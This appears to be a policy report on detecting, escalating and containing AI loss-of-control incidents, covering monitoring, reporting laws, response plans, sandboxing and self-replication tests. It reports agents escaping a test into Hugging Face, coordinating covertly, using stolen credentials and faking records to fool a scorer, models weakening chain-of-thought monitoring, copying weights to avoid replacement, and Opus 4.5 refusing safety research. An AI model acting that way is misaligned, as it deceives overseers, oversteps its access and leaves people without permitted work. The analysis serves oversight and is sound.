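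Chain-of-thought monitoring also seems to be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. The company's safety documentation, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary text.

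OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The other finding makes this result hard to interpret. If the monitors rely partly on written reasoning, and Astra writes less that is incriminating, some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

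A model's design may be one cause of the decline. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers of calculation several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring models by reading their reasoning valuable but "fragile". In February, Anthropic had listed developments that could invalidate its own risk assessment, including a new mechanism allowing far more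 reasoning outside readable text.

If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic generally tries to avoid scoring the reasoning, but a technical error gave scoring software access to it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's trial-and-error training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6. The company does not know whether it changed what the models write.

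In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts the safety case that Anthropic published in August, partly because it assumes that staff will detect misbehaviour mainly through reasoning traces. He also points out that the company did not notice at the time that models in about 141,000 evaluation runs could reach the internet. His first point is a fair worry about future models. The second is a different kind of failure, because even honest reasoning traces help only if someone reads them, and Anthropic was not monitoring most evaluations.

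### Examining a model's internal states

As a model runs, it produces very large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas, such as deception or the belief that a situation is a test. These patterns might reveal something that doesn't appear in the model's actions or writing. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which thezvi quotes, allows for this, since it includes harmful calculations that nobody can observe. Only people with access to the weights can do this work, which means the developer, its chosen partners and, for an open-weight model, anyone.

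Researchers cannot yet read a model's internal states as they would read a transcript, but Anthropic has used them in part to check its tests. It altered Mythos Preview's internal state so that the model would treat simulated scenarios as more real, then looked for worse behaviour. The results gave some evidence that the model's good behaviour was not merely due to suspecting a test. But Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only for that reason, and it did not apply the method in its most realistic tests. For now, internal states can usefully supplement the other monitors but cannot replace them.

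### Signs visible from outside

People outside the developer can sometimes see a system's effects even when they can't observe the system itself, as Hugging Face did in July. A network operator can see how much data leaves a building, and a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses.

These signs are most useful for noticing that a person or a model is copying weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, partly so that moving files of several terabytes takes long enough to attract attention. A hypothetical two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. The volume of traffic or computing reveals little about its purpose, however, since chips running a rogue agent may look from outside much like chips answering ordinary requests.

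Users and independent researchers also notice problems that the developer has missed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in AI safety research. Anthropic had missed this and learned of it before release only because it had invited outside testing. Ordinary users tend to report obviously strange behaviour. They are much less likely to expose subtle sabotage, which may look like a normal mistake.

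### Governments and open-weight models

The largest blind spots occur where several of these sources fail together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models adapted for national security work, which refuse fewer requests than the public versions. The models run on Amazon's cloud networks for secret and top-secret data, and every user must hold a security clearance. Anthropic does not monitor their use. Government agencies have obvious reasons not to send usage records to a contractor, and they may run monitors of their own. But Anthropic cannot check whether those monitors work, and the public is unlikely to learn what they find.

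Anthropic says its limited view of government use also makes it harder to design realistic tests, and so to be confident of catching behaviour that an adversary had planted. In its report on Opus 4.6, it considered how a model might distort decisions inside a major government and rated monitoring as only a weak protection. It relied more on its evidence that the model had no goal of doing so, and on its expectation that governments would adopt AI cautiously. That expectation could quickly become outdated, and Anthropic would have few ways of finding out.

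The developer of an open-weight model receives no record of what a downloaded copy does or writes. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to monitor it, and can remove any monitor that came with it. Tests before release cover only the version the developer released. Anthropic observes that even small amounts of further training can significantly change a model's behaviour, and it expects to need new checks for nearly every retrained version of its own models. Nobody can check every altered copy of a model that anyone can download.

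Open weights help detection by letting independent researchers examine a model's internal states without asking permission, and these researchers may find faults that the developer missed. But they can't learn what another copy is doing on a stranger's machine by studying their own. They can only look for outside signs, such as unusual traffic, heavy computing use or reports from victims, who can report an attack only after it has begun.

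## Thresholds, incident reports and response plans

When a monitor or an outsider notices dangerous behaviour, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency, what to do about it and whom to tell. This is usually the developer's staff, because they hold the evidence. An escalation threshold settles part of the decision in advance. It is an agreed condition for treating an alert as an emergency and taking set actions, so that whoever is on duty doesn't have to weigh stopping an expensive test against a danger that may not exist.

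OpenAI's on-call staff faced this choice on 27 June 2026, when they found the agents' message board and let the test continue. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted an escalation threshold that makes pausing the default. Staff who still can't rule out a serious alert after 30 minutes must now pause the activity.

### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a more general scale. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and they borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed signs of a coming threat. Their scale uses seven such signs, or indicators:

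- *Scheming* is covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave well.
- *Deception* is systematically giving people false beliefs.
- *Manipulation* is exploiting vulnerable users, or coordinating with other AI systems in a way that gets around human control.
- *Self-preserving behaviour* is acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition* is obtaining access, permissions or data beyond the system's limits.
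- *Goal misgeneralisation* is pursuing a goal that worked in training but isn't the intended one. In one experiment, a program learned to play a game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept running to the right.
- *Drift* is a gradual loss of good behaviour while a system is in use.

The table sets the criteria for each level beside the facts of the Hugging Face breach.

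| Level | Main criteria | How the breach compares |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators anywhere | Does not fit |
| 1, low | Indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations | The agents were taking a test, but they entered a real company's systems |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production (ordinary use), or several research findings about the same indicator | Fits if an escaped test counts as production |
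| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency or sophistication | At least two indicators occurred together |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or autonomous operation outside intended limits that undermines safety mechanisms | Fits the second set of criteria and some of the first |
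| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; or an AI system's pursuit of the wrong goals has cascading effects across connected systems | Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI could still stop them |

A company would struggle to justify level 1 on the grounds that everything began in an evaluation, because the evaluation was no longer controlled once agents were running commands on another company's machines.

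The choice between levels 3 and 4 depends partly on how many indicators are met. The agents clearly acquired resources without authorisation, since they used strangers' credentials and took administrator rights. Their message board fits the part of the manipulation indicator about coordination between AI systems. These two indicators are enough for level 3. The candidates for a third are all debatable. Some agents faked command records, but they did it to fool an automated scorer, and the definition of deception refers to false beliefs in humans. Goal misgeneralisation is plausible, because training had sometimes rewarded one of the models for probing its surroundings. Neither detailed account of the breach gives good evidence of self-preservation.

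The wording of level 4 is also ambiguous. Its first four conditions are separated by semicolons, and it isn't clear whether a case must meet all of them. The breach doesn't meet the condition about widespread production incidents. But the alternative condition requires only that systems can operate autonomously outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms, and the agents did both. Level 4 is probably the best reading, although someone else could reasonably choose level 3.

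It is also unclear whether the level describes a single event or the general danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite as a model the UK's terrorism threat levels, which describe the general danger in a country, but they also cite a US scale that rates the severity of individual cyber incidents. If the AI scale rates events, the breach can be a 4 and the next incident a 1. If it rates the general danger, a single breach puts the whole world at "severe", and the scale has no rule for lowering the level again.

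The same ambiguity would have made the scale of little use to OpenAI's on-call staff two weeks before the breach. They could have called the June activity level 1, because it had arisen in an evaluation, or level 3, because the agents were coordinating and gaining access they shouldn't have had. The scale sets no action for any level, so neither answer would have settled whether to stop the test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave mitigation to later publications and don't say which level applies today. Their scale is better suited to briefing officials on a trend than to deciding how to respond to an alert. On-call staff need a condition they can check in minutes, such as whether an agent in a sealed test has reached the internet.

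### Thresholds in company frameworks

In RAND's 2025 study, Somani and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' published safety frameworks, which had no clear threshold for an emergency response and no consistent approach to escalation. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments give developers' employees protected channels for raising concerns.

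Many frameworks contain a different kind of threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025 has "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on development or release. The EU's code of practice, published the same month, commits developers to defining tiers of risk by capability, including at least one that no current model has reached.

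Some later changes concern loss of control. In September 2025, Google DeepMind updated its framework to cover models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note. That month, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into four severity levels.

A capability threshold helps a developer decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it, but it doesn't cover how staff should respond when an agent is found somewhere it shouldn't be. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does, but it applies to only one company. The Chinese guidelines grade actual incidents, but Zhang and colleagues observe that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. None of these approaches gives companies the shared threshold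 that RAND found missing.

### Duties to report

Lawmakers have done more to specify who must be told about an incident. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with binding duties under the AI Act.

Two bills would create federal duties in the United States. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Both bills went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026; Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte told an industry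 conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incidents | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days otherwise | State authorities | Mount an emergency response |
| New York RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities | Respond to the incident |
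| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; other limits for other harms | The EU's AI Office | Use the information in a response, but not treat the report as an admission of wrongdoing |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; certain dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | Commerce Department, which must tell congressional leaders within 48 hours in the most urgent cases and 30 days in others | Act against the danger and share the report with other agencies, but not use it to regulate or penalise the developer |
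| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Loss of control; unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Commerce Department; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases | Review the report and pass it to state attorneys general who ask to receive such reports |

In Moran's bill, the 48-hour deadline applies to the Commerce Department, not the developer. The bill's text limits it to reports that present "an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". A press release on Capitol Releases describes the deadline more loosely, also applying it to evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously.

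Even the shortest of these deadlines is long compared with the July attack, in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. A report is therefore more likely to help prevent future incidents than to stop the one it describes.

For the breach itself, the proposed deadlines would have changed little. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July and announced it the next day, sooner than either the 72-hour or the seven-day limit would have required. They could have made more difference to the takeover of the package server in June. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the clock starts when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The result depends on when that was:

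- If OpenAI had enough information on 27 June, when responders traced the activity to the test, its report was due by 4 July, a week before agents entered Hugging Face.
- If the clock started on 5 July, when investigators had found the administrator-level compromise, the report was due by 12 July, a day after the intrusion began.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June or 8 July, before the intrusion in either case. But OpenAI would first have had to decide that the June activity was a "critical safety incident". Loss of control is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, but the bill's list of definitions does not include the term.

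An early report might have helped even if no official had acted on it, because a company would almost certainly have to tell its own senior staff before sending a formal report to the government. OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood the problem when cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Moran's bill also exempts some behaviour seen in tests, where many of the known incidents began. Developers need not report behaviour that they elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act once deployed. Without an exemption like this, a company would have to report every successful attempt to provoke bad behaviour, which could discourage it from looking. OpenAI would have had only a weak claim to the exemption. It had told the agents to hack, but the test was designed to elicit attacks on named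 targets, not on OpenAI's own package server, and a version of one of the models was already in public use.

The near-miss clause is unusually broad. It covers cases in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck or another circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. A company would have to report an escape that did no damage because the agent happened to find nothing worth attacking.

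Moran's bill restricts how officials may use an incident report, to encourage companies to report promptly and candidly. A report can't serve as evidence against the company that sent it, and no government may base regulation or enforcement against that company on it, except to enforce the duty to report. Penalties for breaking that duty can reach $2 million a day. The company remains liable for the incident itself if someone can prove the case from other evidence. These restrictions are reasonable if the main problem is that governments don't know what is happening, but less so if a company keeps reporting similar failures, because the regulator would learn of the pattern and be unable to act on it directly.

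The Commerce Department could use a report to respond to a danger, but Moran's bill gives it no new power to halt a model. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the technical means to halt a model (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, 2026).

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how senior US officials might handle an emergency once it reached them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each two-hour session has 10 to 16 participants and needs no preparation. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different people each time.

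The scenario has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and their motives are unknown.

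In all four runs, participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and share control of its networks with China in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second. Participants therefore asked for a way to attribute AI attacks quickly and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

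They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model at short notice. Many noted that most of these experts work for private companies, and that the government would depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing. They asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure, and one group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the communications officials would use to coordinate.

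Participants wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines, and they said the United States had neither thought one through nor built the capabilities for it. All four groups tried to shut down vulnerable systems selectively but were unsure whether this was possible. In the second turn they also wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should help, for instance by destroying dangerous machines.

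An exercise like this can show which decisions people find hard and what information they ask for. All four groups got stuck on attribution, which suggests it would be hard in a real incident. The Hugging Face breach supports this on a much smaller scale. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI told it, a week after the intrusion ended.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether a response would work. RAND's scenario assumed that the agents had already spread around the world, so the participants' conclusion that an effective response might be nearly impossible partly reflects that assumption. Participants also believed that no plan existed, but officials don't know about every plan, so an inspection of the government's plans would be stronger evidence.

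The make-up of the groups matters too. By RAND's counts, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts. One session had 12 participants, including nine junior analysts and no principal. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and its own analysts picked out the key issues from notes. Smith and colleagues call the report an initial view. They suggest that future groups could receive some of the capabilities these groups asked for, such as rapid attribution. That would be a better test because it could show whether the capabilities change people's decisions.

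### Published response plans

Several researchers have outlined the kind of plan that the participants wanted. Gruetzemacher's is the most detailed on what to shut down, and it matches the response to the type of incident. When control fails by accident, for example because many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. When a system intentionally works against its operators, he recommends a planned series of escalating steps that people deliberately authorise, because a wrong decision could have very serious consequences.

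He divides both kinds of response into three severity classes. Class 0 measures are local, such as isolating a system or triggering an automatic kill switch. Class 1 measures include splitting up or shutting down networks and denying access to computing power. Class 2 measures against a hostile system include cutting off electricity and industrial production, even if this causes catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse, such as human extinction. For accidents, Class 2 means coordinated shutdowns across several countries.

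Circuit-breakers are the more practical half of this plan. Operators can install them now, with little political difficulty and without having to determine what an AI system intends. The other half requires someone to determine whether a system is hostile and how severe the incident is, but Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. The Hugging Face breach shows how difficult these judgments could be, even though it was far too small to meet his definition of loss of control. The agents' coordination was emergent, as in his accidental cases, but they also kept finding new ways around the repairs to the package server, as a hostile system would.

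*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would detect and respond to three scenarios: a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights, and the use of a model to make biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees of the AI company are worried but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper's ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, auditors inside AI companies, a clear division of responsibility between agencies, and regular drills.

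In 2024, Wasil and colleagues also called for formal response plans with "triggers" for activating them, and for an emergency unit to coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. Their recommendations don't specify the triggers, though every other plan depends on them. RAND's participants were still asking for a plan a year later. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026, might grow into such an emergency unit.

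AI could fit into China's existing general emergency system. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Authorities try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for warning signs, respond when one occurs, and rebuild afterwards. The national emergency plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's guidelines apply the four phases to generative AI services. Under these guidelines, providers should monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly in an emergency and review their own performance afterwards.

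A country with an established system like this has less to work out in a crisis, because it has already assigned responsibilities and planned how to mobilise resources. But Zhang and colleagues find that much of the technical work for AI remains to be done. Their own proposals mostly concern the first two phases, and when they compare AI with fire safety, they emphasise fire-resistant building codes more than fire escapes. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain the kind of capability thresholds described above.

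## Containing a system before and after it escapes

Engineers can usually plan carefully how to confine an AI system on their own machines before it runs. But limiting its spread after it escapes is hurried work, and it depends on outsiders such as cloud companies and victims, who may not know that anything is wrong.

### Limits set in advance

Most operators start with a sandbox. They can then restrict the agent to a list of approved network addresses and give it only the permissions its task requires. They can also issue short-lived credentials, which are access keys that expire after perhaps an hour, so an agent gains much less from hiding a copy.

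Isolation tends to fail for mundane reasons, such as somebody misconfiguring a setting or leaving a connection open because the work depends on it, as OpenAI did with its package server. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark for systematically testing whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. AISI has also used leading AI models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform.

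An agent can learn a lot about its operators without leaving its sandbox. AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on that platform, with some countermeasures in place. The agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such knowledge could help a system recognise that it is being tested, or choose which person to deceive.

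Even a perfect sandbox can't block access that its operator allows. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. No model escaped its sandbox, as the institute stresses in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, but that did not protect the people the agents targeted.

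### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues, the Apollo Research team, offer a way to decide what to allow. They ask operators to examine three things:

- The *deployment context* is the system's use together with the environment it works in. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military environment, but it carries far less risk than one that helps select targets.
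- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- *Permissions* are the actions it has authority to take through those affordances. An agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts, but lack permission to publish any.

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to manage its cloud servers. The agent rents more servers when traffic rises, removes idle ones, installs updates and repairs faults. In the loosest arrangement, it has an administrator's key to the retailer's entire cloud account. It could read the customer database, delete the backups, rent any number of machines at the retailer's expense and create new accounts for itself. Stix and colleagues single out the power to create cloud accounts and manage credentials, because a system could use it to give itself resources or greater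 privileges.

The table shows how the retailer could restrict this agent, and what each restriction would cost.

| Part of the framework | Restriction | Harm it limits | Usefulness it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The agent manages test servers only | A mistake cannot take the live shop offline | Staff still have to run the live shop, which was the main reason for having an agent |
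| Affordance | No tool for creating accounts or keys | The agent cannot easily give itself a second way in | An engineer must set up each new service |
| Affordance | Network access only to the cloud provider's controls and approved update sites | The agent has few routes for attacking outsiders or sending data away | It cannot search the web when it meets an unfamiliar fault |
| Permission | At most 20 new servers a day, none with AI chips | The agent cannot run up a huge bill or rent hardware suited to running a large model | On an exceptionally busy day, the shop slows down until a person raises the limit |
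| Permission | A person must approve every deletion | The agent cannot wipe the backups on its own | Repairs at night wait until somebody wakes up |
| Permission | Keys expire after an hour | A leaked or hidden key soon stops working | Long jobs may break off halfway |

Some of these restrictions offer a much better trade-off between safety and usefulness than others. The agent seldom needs to create accounts, so removing that tool loses the retailer little and rules out one of the worst possibilities. Confining the agent to test servers is very safe but gives up most of the benefit. Human approval can quickly take up a lot of staff time. If the agent makes 300 changes a day and each takes five minutes to check, the retailer needs 25 hours of staff time every day. If only 30 changes need approval, it needs two and a half hours. Staff with fewer requests to review may also read them more carefully,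 which matters because Anthropic found that its own employees tended to approve commands without much thought.

How the retailer enforces a permission also matters. If the limit of 20 servers is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can ignore it, as OpenAI's agents ignored the instruction to attack only through a named weakness. If the cloud provider's software rejects any request for a twenty-first server, the agent can exceed the limit only by finding a fault in that software or obtaining somebody else's key.

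A system can also get around a limit by asking for more access. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting it. The retailer's agent, for example, might tell a tired engineer that it could fix the shop at once if it had administrator rights. The claim might be true, which would make the request harder to refuse.

Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards. For other uses, they expect economic and military competition to weaken the limits, because every restriction makes a system less useful. They also think future systems may get around the limits in unforeseeable ways. They call the likely result a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

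The framework works best for agents with narrow jobs, like the retailer's. It is harder to apply to agents that do AI research or test cyberattacks, because those jobs may require running unfamiliar code, using large amounts of computing power and looking for ways into other systems. Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes setting, so the most caution is needed under the framework in some of the settings where restrictions interfere most with the work.

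### Protecting the weights

All these limits apply to one installation of a model, not to a copy of the weights that someone steals or the model sends out. Developers therefore try to stop the weights from leaving. Anthropic, for example, slows outgoing data.

The level of protection varies between companies. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American schemes for enforcing security rules, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then set out four options for AI:

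- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, government-run break-in tests and the power to suspend operations.
- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its standards.
- The industry could run its own certification scheme.
- Companies could continue to regulate themselves, with more government help on matters such as intelligence about threats and the vetting of staff.

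Mitch and colleagues rate the first option highest for security and consider it the most likely to produce defences against a foreign state, but it would also burden companies the most. They don't recommend one option for everyone, because the choice depends partly on how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be. The voluntary options have a particular weakness for containment, because a dangerous copy could escape from one developer with poor security even if most developers of equally capable models have excellent security.

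Securing a model's weights also doesn't prevent an agent from reaching outside systems while the model stays on its developer's machines, as apparently happened in the Hugging Face breach. The agents sent commands over the internet from OpenAI's own machines, so stricter limits on network access would have helped more than better protection for the weights.

### Whether a model could copy itself

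*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the agent's weights, its other software and whatever it needs to run. If an agent did this, responders would have to find and disable every copy.

AISI's RepliBench tests measure some of the necessary abilities, namely obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%.

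That is fast progress, but the 60% figure isn't a model's chance of escaping and copying itself, because RepliBench tests the parts separately, in a sandbox, often with simulated versions of services such as banks and cloud companies. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete the parts in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), or more often if it could retry the stages that failed. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI judged at the time that they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

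RepliBench is more useful for ruling self-replication out than for proving that a model can do it. AISI explains that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself without being told to. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether copies persist and work in different computing environments, and also found significant obstacles, including models' trouble retaining the information they needed during the task.

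Newer experiments have combined the parts. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The group counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. Its published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so the table also gives successes as a share of all runs.

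| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% (6 of 43) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% (29 of 40) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% (0 of 50) |
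| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |

Refusals are a real safeguard in the Claude and GPT models, so the last column better shows what an ordinary user could get them to do. The higher figure is more informative for open-weight models, because AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove their trained tendency to refuse.

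The targets were easy. Each server had one simple weakness and no further defences, and the researchers had made sure it could run the model. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stayed with their developers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. Most models broke into the server fairly often but had more trouble setting up the copy, which fits AISI's finding about the later stages. Still, Opus 4.6 largely overcame that difficulty, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models.

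Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. In other runs, some agents downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of transferring them from the first machine. Limits on outgoing data can't stop that, because the weights of an open-weight model are already public.

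These experiments measure ability, and the evidence on whether models would copy themselves unprompted is mixed. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. But Air and colleagues cite two studies in which models did try. In a 2024 study by Meinke and others, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In a 2025 study by Zhang and others (not the one on China's emergency planning), more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Such scenarios give a model an obvious reason to make copies, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, but they make it unwise to assume that a capable model would never try.

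Developers have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety frameworks. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases. The timing is awkward because measured success rates rose sharply over the same period, though there may be good reasons to focus on other dangers.

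### Limiting the spread after an escape

Suppose the retailer chose the loosest arrangement. An engineer has just noticed that over the past two weeks, the retailer's agent created a second administrator account, rented servers from another cloud company and used them to enter a supplier's network.

The engineer would probably isolate the affected machines first by blocking their network connections. Switching them off would also stop the activity, but it could destroy evidence in memory about where else the agent has been.

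Next, the retailer has to revoke the agent's credentials, including any that the agent created. If staff cancel only the original key, the agent can use an account it created to make another. Staff also have to replace every password and key that the agent could have read, which can take a long time if it has read hundreds, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. Revoking everything at once is safest, but the agent stays active while staff compile the full list. Short-lived credentials reduce the problem because many will already have expired.

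The rented servers are outside the retailer's control, so it has to ask the other cloud company to suspend the account. That company will want proof that the request is genuine, since a criminal could use a false report to take a competitor offline. If the agent used an invented name, the retailer may be unable to prove that its agent opened the account. The two companies would save time if they had agreed beforehand on an emergency contact and a standard of proof.

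The retailer also needs to warn its supplier, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what happened. Only the supplier can search its own network for anything the agent left behind and lock the agent out. An early warning may embarrass the retailer or expose it to a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to wait until it is certain.

Much of this is ordinary computer security. Gruetzemacher notes that the stages of his plan closely match the standard cycle published by NIST, in which responders prepare for an incident, detect and analyse it, contain it, remove its cause, recover, and review what happened. Somani and colleagues say that firewalls, malware detection and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity) are essential but may not be enough.

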